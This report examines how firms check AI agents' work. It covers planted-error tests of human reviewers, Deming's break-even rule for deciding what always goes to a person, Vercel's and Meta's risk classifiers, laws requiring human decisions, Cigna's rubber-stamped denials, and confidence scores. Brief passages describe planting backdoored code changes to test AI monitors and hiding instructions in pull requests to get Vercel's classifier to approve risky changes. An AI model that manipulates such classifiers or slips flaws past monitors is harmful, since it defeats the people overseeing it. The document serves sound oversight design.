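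Data-labelling companies plant gold-standard items, whose correct labels experts have agreed in advance, and stop using labellers who get too many wrong. Content moderation teams also use them. The method suits questions with a clear answer. If two specialists would disagree about whether a post breaks the rules, a moderator marked wrong on it has a fair complaint. For the same reason, a firm reviewing refunds should avoid planting goodwill refunds that one manager would allow and another wouldn't.

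Staff may resent being tested, especially if their jobs depend on the result. Baggage screeners reported that projected threats made their work more engaging, according to Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, which is mildly reassuring. Individual scores are also very noisy. Fifty planted errors a week among the refunds firm's 14 reviewers comes to about four each. Someone who catches 60% in the long run will miss all four in about one week in forty. If all 14 reviewers perform at that level, one of them will score zero about every three weeks, so a firm that disciplines people on weekly scores will mostly be punishing bad luck.

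### Planted errors as practice

Planting errors also makes errors more common, which changes how people review. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes a 2007 experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues made targets more common, their only successful remedy for missed rare targets. Volunteers searched 1,000 X-ray images of luggage, 2% of which contained a target, without being told whether they were right. Between these searches, the researchers inserted ten bursts of 40 images, half with a target, and gave feedback after each one. The volunteers missed no larger a share of the rare targets than people miss when half the images contain a target.

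But they also raised more false alarms, and were no better overall at telling images with a target from images without one. The bursts had made them readier to report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* attributes this to searchers receiving feedback only during the bursts, which led them to take the bursts as a guide to how common targets were throughout. Two later studies, of airport screeners and of specialists who read cervical smears, found that bursts made people readier to report a problem and also better at telling whether there was one.

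Chen and Howe say the effect wears off within a few dozen cases, which in a laboratory might take a few minutes. Nobody seems to know whether it fades with the number of cases or with time, and the answer matters a lot for slow work like refunds. If it fades with the number of cases, it would last for perhaps two hours of refunds at 3 minutes each. A burst of 40 refunds also takes two hours, so keeping the effect going all day would roughly double the cost of review.

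Becker and colleagues tried scattering the practice cases instead. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of 250 searches. Adding 50 practice searches with feedback raised the share of real targets they found, whether the practice came in one burst or at random points. In review work, a firm can also use scattered cases to track the catch rate through the day.

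The benefit was mostly limited to targets like the planted ones. When people searched for both a T and an O and every planted target was a T, they got better at finding Ts but not Os. In a later experiment, one letter made up 80% of the planted targets and another made up 20%. People's hit rate for the common letter rose from 70.5% to 78.9%. Their hit rate for the rarer letter rose from 66.9% to 69.9%, a change small enough to be chance. Eye tracking showed that people looked first at shapes resembling the target they had seen most often, which may explain the difference. A firm that reviews refunds and plants only wrong amounts may therefore be training its reviewers to look mainly for wrong amounts.

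People found more of the commonly planted targets even without feedback telling them which searches were practice, but only those who got feedback improved on the rarely planted ones. Becker and colleagues recommend giving feedback, particularly after a miss.

They saw no increase in false alarms, but the rate was already below 2.2%, because few people mistake an L for a T when they look straight at it. Chen and Howe's experiments used blurrier targets meant to resemble tumours and may be a better guide to doubtful cases. Chen and Howe planted enough cases to raise the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%, told participants about them, and compared this with having two people read every image. Participants with planted cases found more targets in the second experiment and raised more false alarms, with about the same overall accuracy. Chen and Howe advised against trying the method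 in a clinic. Each experiment had only about 14 initial readers, though, and double reading is a demanding comparison, since most firms that review AI agents have one person look at each case.

More false alarms would matter little to the refunds firm when reviewers check a sample of 450 refunds it has already paid, but they would matter more if reviewers had to approve refunds before payment. In that case, one extra false rejection per 100 correct refunds would make about 99 customers a week wait longer for money they are owed.

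### Recommendations for AI agents

Reid and colleagues' August 2026 framework is the fullest guidance for firms that want to test their reviewers. It groups multi-agent systems into three tiers: those where one organisation governs all the agents, those where several organisations share agreed rules, and those where agents meet in the open with no central authority. It lists testing human reviewers among the controls for the first tier, where the firm can act alone. Reid and colleagues worry about "oversight saturation", which happens when agents produce work faster than people can check it. They point out that this can set in unnoticed long before anything visibly fails.

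They recommend putting synthetic failures, known bad outputs or replays of near misses into the stream of approvals and measuring how many the reviewers catch. They would also track how long cases wait, approvals per hour, time spent on each case, and how often reviewers escalate or override. If the reviewers' load passes a preset limit, the firm should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. They would also have reviewers decide some cases from scratch to keep up their skills. The proposals are reasonable, but they draw on research into fatigue and over-trust, not on trials of the whole package in firms that run agents.

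Pistillo and colleagues, at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, want governments to ask the leading AI companies for a broader measure. The companies would plant flaws, such as a code change with a hidden backdoor, across everything the agents do, and count the share that gets past the automated monitors and the human reviewers. This tests both whether a bad action reaches a reviewer and whether the reviewer notices it.

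The refunds firm could miss far more errors than its reviewers' catch rate suggests. Suppose it plants 100 errors before the software assigns confidence scores, and half score below the threshold and are escalated, as half of the agent's real errors are. If reviewers catch 60% of the errors they see, they stop 30 of the 50 escalated ones and one or two more in a 5% sample of the rest. About 68 of the 100 escape. Planted errors may not get the same confidence scores as real ones, so a firm would need to check that before relying on the figure.

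Pistillo and colleagues reported in November 2026 that nobody had run, or at least published, a planted-error test of the people who review what AI monitors flag. Apollo Research has planted failures to test Anthropic's and OpenAI's automated checks, but not their human reviewers. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not evaluated its human review step extensively, and OpenAI lists reliability standards for its reviewers as future work. Pistillo and colleagues add that such a test would probably overstate how many errors reviewers catch, because people behave differently when they suspect they are being tested.

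The closest published result is Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, but it did not test a firm's own reviewers in their daily work. Companies that use agents for refunds or customer service may be running their own tests, but they have little incentive to publish a low catch rate, and a high one would raise questions about how hard the planted errors were to catch.

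## Deciding which actions always go to a person

A firm that knows roughly how often its agent is wrong, and how many errors its reviewers catch, can work out where review is worth the money. It has to do this separately for each class of action, such as refunds above $1,000 or replies to legal complaints, because the error rate and the cost of an error vary widely between classes. Every action in a class where review is worth the money goes to a person, however confident the agent is.

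### The break-even rule

The usual rule comes from factory inspection. In his 1986 book *Out of the Crisis*, the American statistician W. Edwards Deming argued that a manufacturer buying parts should, under certain conditions, inspect either all of them or none. Let *k1* be the cost of inspecting one part, *k2* the cost of repairing the finished product when a bad part gets into it, and *p* the share of parts that are bad. Inspecting everything costs *k1* per part. Inspecting nothing costs *p* × *k2* per part on average. The two are equal when

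*p* = *k1* ÷ *k2*

If the share of bad parts is higher than that, the manufacturer should inspect every part, and if it is lower, none. Inspecting half the parts is never the cheapest choice, because if checking one part saves money on average, so does checking the next.

SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) retells two of Deming's examples. A television maker was testing every integrated circuit at 30 cents apiece. A bad circuit cost $30 to repair, so testing them all would have saved money only if more than 1% were bad. The actual rate was 0.015%, so the maker was wasting almost 30 cents on each circuit, or $17.76 on a television with 60 of them. A department store could check a transaction for 25 cents, and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so the break-even error rate was one in two thousand. One transaction in a thousand was wrong, so the store saved money by checking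 them all.

For an AI agent, *k1* is the cost of a review and *k2* is the cost of an escaped error. The break-even error rate is *k1*/*k2*. If a review costs $2 and an escaped error costs $50, that rate is 4%. For refunds where an escaped error costs $1,000, it is 0.2%. If the agent gets 1% of both kinds of action wrong, the firm should review every one of those refunds and let the other actions through without review.

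The rule assumes that inspectors find every bad part, but Deming knew that they don't. He warned in *Some Theory on the Influence of the Inspector and Environmental Conditions* (1972) that different inspectors will get different results even on the same items. To correct for missed errors, the firm divides the break-even rate by the share of errors that reviewers catch. Reviewers who catch half the errors prevent half the loss, so errors have to be twice as common before a $2 review pays for itself.

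| Cost of an escaped error | Break-even if reviewers catch every error | If they catch 50% | If they catch 14% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 | 4% | 8% | 29% |
| $200 | 1% | 2% | 7% |
| $1,000 | 0.2% | 0.4% | 1.4% |

The last column uses the rate from Anthropic's test of permission prompts. With reviewers that inattentive, a firm whose agent gets 1% of its $1,000 refunds wrong would save money by not reviewing them. But it could save more by improving the review. If reviewers took six minutes instead of three, with the full order history on screen, and caught 80% of errors at a cost of $4 a case, each review would prevent $8 of losses on average.

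The cost of an escaped error is harder to estimate than the cost of a review. In *The Choice of Lot Inspection Plans on the Basis of Cost*, an old General Electric paper, Satterthwaite and Grad multiply the cost of a complaint by the chance that a defect leads to one. If a wrongly refused refund costs the firm $200 when the customer complains, and a quarter of customers complain, the error costs $50 on average. Satterthwaite and Grad also point out that fixing a defect often costs more than the trouble it would have caused, so a firm that overpays a customer by $12 may sensibly not try to recover the money.

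Their formulas also include the cost of rejecting good material. A refunds firm that requires approval before action should likewise add the cost of delaying correct refunds and of rejecting some by mistake. If that comes to 50 cents a case, each review costs $2.50 in total, and break-even for a $50 error rises from 4% to 5%.

### Where the arithmetic fails

The formula uses averages, which are a poor guide to rare and irreversible harm. Each week, the hypothetical refunds agent makes 2 severe errors and full review costs $20,000. If reviewers catch half of the severe errors, full review pays for itself on those alone once each one costs more than $20,000. A firm can do this calculation for a large overpayment, but not for an agent that deletes a customer's only copy of a file or sends medical records to a stranger, because nobody can say what the harm costs. And if one error could bankrupt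 the firm, a low average loss doesn't make the risk acceptable. A firm should have a person review every such action, whatever the error rate.

Even the cost of ordinary errors can be hard to estimate. In *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives*, Baudin (2017), a manufacturing specialist, accepts the logic of Deming's rule but says that most of the cost of a defect is damage to the firm's reputation, which is hard to quantify. An estimate based on complaints has a worse problem, because it leaves out harm to people who don't complain. If an agent wrongly refuses refunds to customers who speak little English, few may object, and the firm's figures will understate the harm. The firm has to decide how much weight to give these customers' losses.

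The rule also needs an error rate, which a new class of action doesn't have. Even if the agent has made no errors so far, the record may be too short to show any. Baudin uses a formula by the mathematician Laplace, which assumes at the start that every error rate is equally likely. After *n* correct results in a row, it puts the chance that the next one is wrong at 1 ÷ (*n* + 2). After 100 correct refunds in a new class, that chance is still about 1%, and it takes about 250 in a row to get below the 0.4% break-even for $1,000 errors. The starting assumption is pessimistic, since a firm would hardly deploy an agent that it thought as likely to be wrong 90% of the time as 10%. But the record counts only if reviewers would have noticed the errors.

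Finally, Deming's rule assumes a stable process. Papadakis, a specialist in industrial inspection, stresses that the manufacturer has to monitor the process continuously and keep out batches made while something was wrong with it. He analysed several manufacturing cases in which full inspection saved money. The manufacturers always hoped to improve the process enough to stop inspecting, but in several cases they failed to do so over a long period, and full inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

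An AI agent may be less stable than a production line. Its error rate can jump from 0.5% to 10% overnight if its developer replaces the underlying model or the firm rewrites its returns policy. SPC for Excel cautions that even "no inspection" means checking often enough to know that the process is still under control.

### Drawing the classes

Firms can divide actions by four features that affect how likely an error is or how much harm it would do: the amount at stake, whether the firm can undo the action, who it affects, and whether the agent has handled such cases before.

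Amount is the easiest criterion to use, because the payment system records it. But if only single refunds over $1,000 need approval, four refunds of $300 to the same customer go through without it. The limit should therefore apply to a customer's total over a week or a month.

A firm can make some actions easier to reverse by delaying them. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that merges some code changes without human review, but only after a delay in which a person can still reject an approved change that came from an automated source. A firm that issues refunds could similarly hold payments for a day.

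Whether an action always goes to a person should depend partly on how many people an error would affect and how well they could cope with it. A wrong reply to one customer is a small matter, but the same mistake in a template sent to 50,000 is not. For some decisions about people, the law requires a person to be involved, whatever the calculated risk.

Novelty matters because the firm has no error rate for a new kind of case. Meta's system deals with this by keeping a separate record for each type of automated task. A task's changes can merge without review only if, over the past 60 days, the task has had a minimum number of merged changes, no production incidents, and few reverts or rejections by people. The system also limits how many changes each task can merge in a day, and it permanently bars some tasks that have caused incidents. Even if two tasks make identical changes, those from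 the task with a history of reverts still go to a person.

The firm also has to decide what happens to a case that fits none of its classes. The safer approach is to list what may skip review and send everything else to a person. Stark, writing for the software company Ona, describes a policy that sends a code change to human review unless it meets every criterion for low risk. Camunda's *Monorepo DevOps Team Processes*, the rules of another software company's team, exempts a short list of changes from a second person's review if an AI has reviewed them, including documentation, typo fixes, small tweaks to internal tools, and configuration changes. Firms should still classify actions by consequence, since a one-line configuration change can take a service offline.

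Suppose the invented refunds firm sorts its 10,000 weekly cases into three classes, and its reviewers catch half the errors they see. The class sizes and costs are also invented.

| Class | Cases | Wrong | Error rate | Cost of an escaped error | Break-even | Always review? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000, within policy | 8,500 | 51 | 0.6% | $50 | 8% | No |
| Under $1,000, needs a policy exception | 1,200 | 42 | 3.5% | $200 | 2% | Yes |
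| $1,000 or more | 300 | 7 | 2.3% | $1,000 | 0.4% | Yes |

If the firm had treated all 10,000 cases as one class, it would have reviewed none of them. The average error costs about $180, so review breaks even at an error rate of about 2.2%, and the agent's overall rate is 1%. Splitting the cases lets the firm find 1,500 that are worth checking. Reviewing them takes 75 hours and costs $3,000 a week, and it prevents about $7,700 in losses. Reviewing the other 8,500 would cost $17,000 and prevent about $1,300. If the two severe errors are both refunds of $1,000 or more, they now also reach a person, although the agent's confidence score was high for both.

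### Vercel's two labels

Vercel, which hosts websites, has published the fullest account of a firm sorting its work into risk classes and then ending mandatory review for one of them. *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* (Phamous, Taylor and Dodds, April 2026) describes a code repository that contains the company's marketing site, documentation, sign-up flow and dashboards. The repository receives over 400 pull requests a week, and until recently a person had to approve every one.

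Those approvals were slow and often showed no sign of scrutiny. Pull requests waited an average of 29 hours between being ready for review and merging. Reviewers approved over half of them without a comment, and rubber-stamped 18% in under five minutes. Vercel concluded that "mandatory review was already theater". The figures don't fully support that conclusion, because two minutes may be enough to review a spelling correction, and Vercel reports no test of whether reviewers caught planted errors.

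Vercel built a classifier on Google's Gemini model that reads each pull request and labels it high or low risk. High-risk changes involve authentication, payments, data integrity, security or infrastructure, and always need a person's approval. Low-risk changes include styling, tests, documentation, restructured code, and features that are still switched off. The model has to quote lines from the change before choosing a label, so that it judges the code and not the title. Vercel tuned it to lean towards the high label because an unnecessary review does less harm than letting risky code through. But if the model finds no evidence of risk in the code, it defaults to "low", which is the opposite of Ona's approach.

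Two hard rules override the model. A pull request that changes 100 or more files is always high risk, and changes to certain protected parts of the code always need a person. These rules matter because whoever writes a change can hide instructions to the model in it. Vercel strips out invisible characters and never lets the classifier approve changes from untrusted authors. It says a successful attack could at worst get one low-risk change approved, but an attacker would try to get a dangerous change labelled low risk, and only the hard rules would reliably stop that. A refunds firm should likewise take the refund amount from its payment system, not from the agent's summary or the customer's message.

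The company introduced the system in three phases:

1. The classifier labelled every pull request, but nothing else changed. Vercel compared the labels with its own assessments and spent about three weeks adjusting the instructions to the model.
2. The classifier posted its label and reasons on each pull request, and engineers could mark a label as incorrect.
3. Low-risk changes no longer needed a human reviewer, although engineers could still ask for one. High-risk changes still needed approval.

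Before the experiment began, Vercel decided it would stop if engineers later reverted more than 5.1% of changes (three times the usual 1.7%), if there were more than 7.2 rollbacks of the deployed site a week, or if the team turned against the system. Setting limits in advance is good practice because bad results are easy to explain away afterward. The revert limit was loose, though. If it applied to the whole repository, the revert rate for low-risk changes could have risen from about 0.4% to about 6% without exceeding it. Vercel also mentions a 1% limit for changes that skipped review, which is a much better safeguard.

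In the third phase, 671 low-risk changes merged without a human reviewer, and engineers reverted none of them. Another 513 low-risk changes were reviewed, and engineers reverted 2 of those (0.39%). The average time to merge across the repository fell from 29 hours to 10.9. Some firms have gone less far. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that AI fully approves 19.2% of code changes at the customer-service software company.

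### How far the Vercel result goes

Vercel found that skipping review made no measurable difference to reverts, but its experiment was too small to detect much. If review had no effect, both reverts would have fallen in the reviewed group about one time in five by chance. Zero reverts in 671 unreviewed changes is also compatible with a true revert rate of up to 0.6%, higher than the reviewed group's 0.39%. To have a good chance of detecting a doubling from 0.4% to 0.8%, Vercel would have needed nearly 6,000 changes in each group, more than half a year of the repository's traffic.

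Vercel also didn't assign changes to the two groups at random. It reports that 43% of low-risk changes got a voluntary review, and the 513 changes in the "control group" are 43% of the 1,184 low-risk changes, so that group seems to consist of changes that somebody chose to have reviewed. Engineers probably ask for a review when they are less sure of their work. If so, the reviewed changes were riskier to begin with, and the comparison can't show what would have happened to them without review.

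Reverts are also a weak measure of error, as He and colleagues acknowledged. Developers often fix a bug with another change instead of reverting the first one, and they may revert a harmless change as a precaution.

Meta's results are far larger but have much the same weaknesses. Adams and colleagues report that its system has reviewed over 535,000 code changes and merged over 331,000. The changes it reviewed were reverted a third as often as other changes and caused production incidents a fiftieth as often. Because the system picks the changes that look safest, this is evidence that Meta can tell safe changes from risky ones, but not that a person would have found nothing to fix in the changes it reviewed. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that the changes were not randomly assigned and that reverts and incidents don't capture every kind of harm.

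They also say that safety did not suffer when Meta raised its cut-off from the safest 25% of changes to the safest 50%. But the reverts and incidents they cite are totals for the whole period, which could hide a decline in safety after the cut-off moved.

Vercel's average revert rate matters less than its classifier's mistakes on security changes. The classifier labels 92% of these changes high risk, so about 8% get the low-risk label and can merge without a reviewer unless they touch protected code. Vercel doesn't report how many security changes there were or how it identified them. If there were 25 in a month, about two would have been mislabelled. A company can tolerate that error rate for button colours, but a single missed security flaw can cost more than the company saved by skipping reviews. By the break-even rule, security changes need review even if flaws are very rare, so a company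 should identify as many of them as it can by fixed rules, such as which files they touch.

Only one change during the experiment caused an incident that Vercel had to roll back. It altered how the site redirects visitors. The classifier labelled it high risk, and a person reviewed and approved it. Vercel presents this as a success for the classifier and a failure for the reviewer, which is fair, but one case is weak evidence of how often either fails.

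Vercel expected reviewers to be more careful when they had less to review, but the evidence is mixed. The average reviewer's load fell from 13 pull requests a week to just over 5, and the time to first review for large high-risk changes fell from 24.7 hours to 9. Reviewers raised a security concern in 27.2% of high-risk reviews, up from 6.3%. But the 27.2% figure comes from the second phase, when reviewers could see the classifier's label and its reasons, so some of them may have been repeating its points. Vercel also doesn't report how many of the concerns were real.

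Reviewers rubber-stamped 11.9% of high-risk changes, down only slightly from 12.4%. Evidently, some people still approved changes without looking, even with a lighter load and a label warning them of the risk. A firm that sends a class of actions to people because errors there are expensive should plant errors in that queue first.

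## When the law requires a human decision

The break-even rule counts only what an error costs the firm. If an insurer wrongly refuses to pay for a blood test, the patient bears the loss and the insurer keeps the money, so the rule gives the insurer no reason to check its refusals. Laws on automated decisions cover such errors, no matter how rarely the agent makes them.

Some of these laws require a person to take part in every decision, so a firm can't cut review to a sample under them. Others allow sampling because they require only that someone can override or stop the system, or that a person reconsiders a decision if someone it affects asks.

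| Rule | Start date | Human involvement required | Can the firm review only a sample? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU data protection law (GDPR), Article 22 | May 2018 | A person in every significant decision, or under an exception, usually a person on request | Only under an exception |
| UK data protection law, Articles 22A to 22D | February 2026 | A person on request; stricter for sensitive data | Yes, for most decisions |
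| EU AI Act, Article 14 | December 2027 and August 2028 | People able to override or stop the system | Often |
| California, health-insurance denials | January 2025 | A clinician for every denial on medical grounds | Only for approvals |
| California, automated decision technology | January 2027 | An opt-out, or an appeal to a person | Yes |
| California, firing by AI alone | Signed September 2026 | A person in every dismissal | No |
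| Singapore, guidance on financial agents | Guidance, not law | Controls in proportion to risk | Yes, for low-risk actions |

### Europe's ban and its exceptions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The law's preamble gives the examples of automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruiting without human intervention. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's highest court, the CJEU, read the article as a ban that applies even if nobody complains.

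The ban has three exceptions. A firm may automate a significant decision if doing so is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it and sets safeguards, or if the person explicitly consents. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the firm must let the person give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

A firm can therefore comply either by involving a person in every significant decision or by qualifying for an exception. Reviewing a random 5% of decisions is not enough by itself, because the other 95% are still fully automated. If an exception covers those decisions, the firm can review any number of them, as long as a person is available to those who ask.

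The case concerned SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A woman whose loan application had failed asked SCHUFA to explain her score. It refused to disclose how it weighted her data, citing trade secrecy, and said its clients made the decisions. But the German court had found that a low score led banks to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU therefore ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision.

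This should worry a firm whose staff approve whatever a score or an agent recommends, but it may not apply directly to a firm reviewing its own agent. The CJEU was concerned about a gap between two companies, in which SCHUFA would escape the rules and the bank couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

The Dutch data protection authority has since fined Uber for automating decisions about its drivers. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed some whose ratings stayed low. The case covered incidents between 2018 and 2022 and began with complaints from 171 French drivers. Mondaq's *A New Sanction Against Uber Based On Automated Decision-Making* adds that Uber could have a person review these decisions,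 but that the authority found these reviews were neither effective nor capable of changing the outcome.

Uber has stopped the practices and appealed. A spokesperson called the fine disproportionate and said the company's policies include human reviews (Sterling, *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*). The courts have yet to decide whether those reviews were enough.

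### The UK's right of challenge

The UK inherited Article 22 and has now loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. These took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions, according to Erskine-Fox in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*. Inside Privacy quotes the data protection regulator, the ICO, describing the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

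Under the amended *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), a firm may automate most significant decisions, but it must tell people about them, let them respond and contest the outcome, and provide a person to intervene on request. A firm can automate decisions that use sensitive data, such as a person's health, ethnicity or religion, only with explicit consent, or if a contract or the law calls for the decision and there is also a substantial public interest.

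A decision counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement". The ICO's draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), rules out spot checks as meaningful involvement because some decisions will not be checked. The person must also be involved before the decision takes effect, while they can still change it.

The four ways of arranging review rank differently under this test than they do by error count. If the refunds firm in the example reviewed all 10,000 cases after the fact, its reviewers would see all 100 errors, but none of the decisions would have had meaningful human involvement when the agent made them. If it instead escalated the 1,000 low-scoring cases before payment, those decisions could pass the test, but the other 9,000 would still count as automated.

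Most refunds probably fall outside these rules, because refusing someone $40 rarely affects them as much as refusing them a loan. The ICO would look at the effect on a person's finances, housing, health, job and choices, and it warns that the same decision can be minor for one person and serious for another. Unless a firm can reliably tell those people apart, it should apply the safeguards to everyone. If the refunds agent could also freeze an account for suspected fraud, the firm would have to consider the rules much more carefully, since the ICO gives a frozen bank account as an example of a decision that can be significant.

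The guidance could still change. According to Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code*, the consultation closed on 29 May 2026, and a code of practice that courts will have to take into account is not expected before 2027. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0*, dated 13 November 2026, still lists the guidance as forthcoming. Ministers can also make regulations defining what counts as meaningful involvement.

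The ICO is also asking for evidence about AI agents. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) reports that the ICO expects firms to set approval thresholds in proportion to what an agent could do with personal data, and that it describes human approval for high-risk actions as an emerging approach. This is compatible with the kind of risk classes a firm would set using the break-even rule.

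### People who can step in

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI to design it so that people can understand its limits, recognise when they are relying on it too much, override its output and stop it. High-risk uses include hiring and credit scoring. An amending law in 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

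Article 14 of the EU AI Act does not generally require a person to approve each output. The oversight it requires depends on the system's risk, autonomy and context, so a firm could comply while reviewing only a sample, if trained staff could spot problems and intervene in time. The main exception is identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. Two competent people must separately confirm such a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

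Complying with the AI Act doesn't exempt a firm from the GDPR. If an employer uses AI to reject job applicants, the AI Act requires a system that people can stop. Article 22 of the GDPR also requires a person to be involved in each rejection, unless an exception applies.

The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's financial regulator, leaves more to the firm's judgement. According to the Business Times article on human oversight, its guidelines urge institutions to match controls to their exposure and to the scale and nature of their AI use. A companion framework for financial agents covers how firms can authorise and record an agent's actions and escalate them to people. Going by that description, a bank could sample an agent's routine paperwork and keep human approval for large transfers. The article also recommends that a person judge rejected loans and suspected fraud, and notes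 that a bank may need a checkpoint for accountability even if reviewers rarely change anything.

### California's three approaches

California is strictest about health insurance. Since January 2025, insurers there may not let AI deny, delay or change care on the grounds that it is medically unnecessary. A licensed physician or another qualified clinician must make that decision after considering the patient's own history and circumstances. The law restricts only decisions that go against the patient, so an insurer can automate approvals and check a sample of them.

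A refunds firm could adopt the same split voluntarily. Suppose the invented agent refuses 1,500 of its 10,000 weekly cases. Having a person decide all 1,500 would take 75 hours and cost $3,000 a week, and no customer would be denied a refund by the agent alone. This would not catch refunds that the agent wrongly grants, but the firm bears those losses itself and can use the break-even rule for them.

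The state's privacy regulations on automated decision technology work more like the UK's rules. From January 2027, covered businesses that use it for significant decisions about lending, housing, education, jobs or healthcare must generally let people opt out. In some cases a business can instead offer an appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. A business that accepts these duties may have people review only a sample of decisions. To avoid the duties, it needs a person who can interpret the output, considers it alongside other relevant information and has authority to change the decision.

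In September 2026 the governor signed a law against firing by AI alone. Sampling cannot satisfy such a law, because an employer that checked only a sample of the dismissals its software recommended would be leaving the rest to AI.

### Telling real review from a signature

Having someone click "approve" on everything does not meet a legal requirement to involve a person, and of these texts, the ICO's draft explains why in the most detail. The reviewer should consider the relevant data, understand how the system works and where it goes wrong, and have the discretion and authority to change the decision. The ICO expects this every time, along with a record of how the person was involved.

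It sets no minimum time per case, but a very short review is good evidence that the rest did not happen, because nobody can consult a customer's order history in two seconds.

Reviewers need the authority to override the system in practice as well as on paper. The Data Protection Report (2019), summarising earlier advice from the ICO, says that reviewers should be confident that nobody will penalise them for doing so. A firm that ranks reviewers by cases per hour undermines that confidence, since disagreeing with the agent usually takes longer than agreeing.

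Under the same advice, firms should flag reviewers who routinely agree with the AI and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its output, because regulators may treat their decisions as solely automated. Careful reviewers will also routinely agree with a good agent, so a firm that has one needs evidence of review other than disagreement, such as which records the reviewer opened, the reasons they gave, and whether they overturned planted errors.

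Nominal review seems to be common. According to Mondaq, the ICO looked at how more than 30 employers used automated hiring tools and found that employers often relied on the tools without effective human oversight.

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The best-documented case of large-scale review in name only predates today's AI agents. In 2023, ProPublica, a non-profit newsroom, and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a system the American health insurer Cigna had built more than a decade earlier. The software compared each test or procedure with a list of the diagnoses for which Cigna considered it acceptable and flagged mismatches. Company doctors then signed the denials in batches.

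According to internal documents, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. At three minutes a claim, they would have needed 15,000 hours. One doctor rejected 121,000 claims in those two months. A former Cigna doctor said that signing off a batch of 50 took about ten seconds.

PxDx gave doctors little time, and former employees said the doctors saw no patient records. The doctors presumably had the authority to refuse to sign, but Cigna sent them a monthly scorecard of how many cases they had cleared. ProPublica could not establish how many of the claims that went through PxDx were approved, so the doctors' overturn rate is unknown. Maryland's insurance regulator said that doctors who were "truly rubber-stamping" the software's output would struggle to comply with state law, which requires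 them to be objective and flexible in each case.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said it built PxDx to speed up payment for routine screenings, and that it was "incorrect" to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It added that these reviews take place after treatment, so they affect who pays, not whether the patient gets care. Much of the reporting relies on unnamed former employees. But Alan Muney, the former executive whose team created the system, said on the record that no doctor or nurse reviewed PxDx claims, and Cigna declined to answer further questions.

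Muney's explanation of the costs shows how the break-even rule can go wrong. Properly reviewing and denying a claim could cost a few hundred dollars, so Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small claims without reviewing them. PxDx made denial almost free by removing the review but keeping the signature. Cigna added a nerve test to the list after estimating in 2014 that this would lead it to deny 17,800 more claims a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial.

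Patients sued Cigna in California in July 2023. Crooks and Liars (2023) describes two of them: Suzanne Kisting-Leung, whose doctor had referred her for an ultrasound because of a possible risk of ovarian cancer, and Ayesha Smiley, who had a vitamin D test. Their complaint called PxDx an improper scheme to deny claims automatically. In March 2025 a federal judge dismissed parts of the case and let others proceed. A ruling at that stage decides whether the allegations, if true, could support a claim, not whether Cigna's reviews were adequate.

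Patients could also appeal, which is roughly the protection a right to later review gives. Nick van Terheyden, a physician, appealed when Cigna refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the denial, saying his records showed no previous deficiency. Van Terheyden then went to an independent reviewer. Seven months after the test, the reviewer found it justified, and Cigna paid. Cigna expected only 5% of people to appeal a PxDx denial. At that rate, about 285,000 of the 300,000 denials would have stood without anyone opening the patient's file.

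## Sending doubtful cases to people by confidence score

Most of a firm's cases remain after it sets aside the actions that a cost rule or a law always requires people to review. A confidence score can pick out the doubtful ones. The hypothetical refunds firm sends cases that score below 90% to people, which comes to 1,000 cases a week.

### Where scores come from

The easiest way to get a confidence score is to instruct the agent to end each case with a number from 0 to 100 for how likely its decision is to be right. This costs almost nothing and works with any model, but the number is just more text the model generates.

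A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and calculates a probability for each. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, average these token probabilities over a whole answer and treat a low average as a sign of doubt. They tested only open models, because models available only through a developer's interface don't expose many of the internal signals they needed. The average also mixes doubt about the decision with doubt about the wording, since a model can give a high probability to approving a refund but low probabilities to the particular words of its email.

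Another method runs the same case several times and counts how often the agent reaches the same decision. If nine of ten runs approve the refund, the score is 90%. *Pause and Reflect* (2026) uses vote shares like this to decide when a model should decline to answer. The extra runs multiply the computing bill, and each must stop before the refund is paid. The method also can't detect consistent mistakes, because an agent that misreads the returns policy the same way every time will score 100%.

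Finally, a firm can train a separate predictor on past runs with known outcomes. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (2026) does this with features of the whole run, such as how uncertain the early steps were and how confidence changed along the way. Labelling the outcomes is expensive because someone has to check each run. A firm that still reviews every action already does this checking, so it should start saving scores and run logs before it cuts review.

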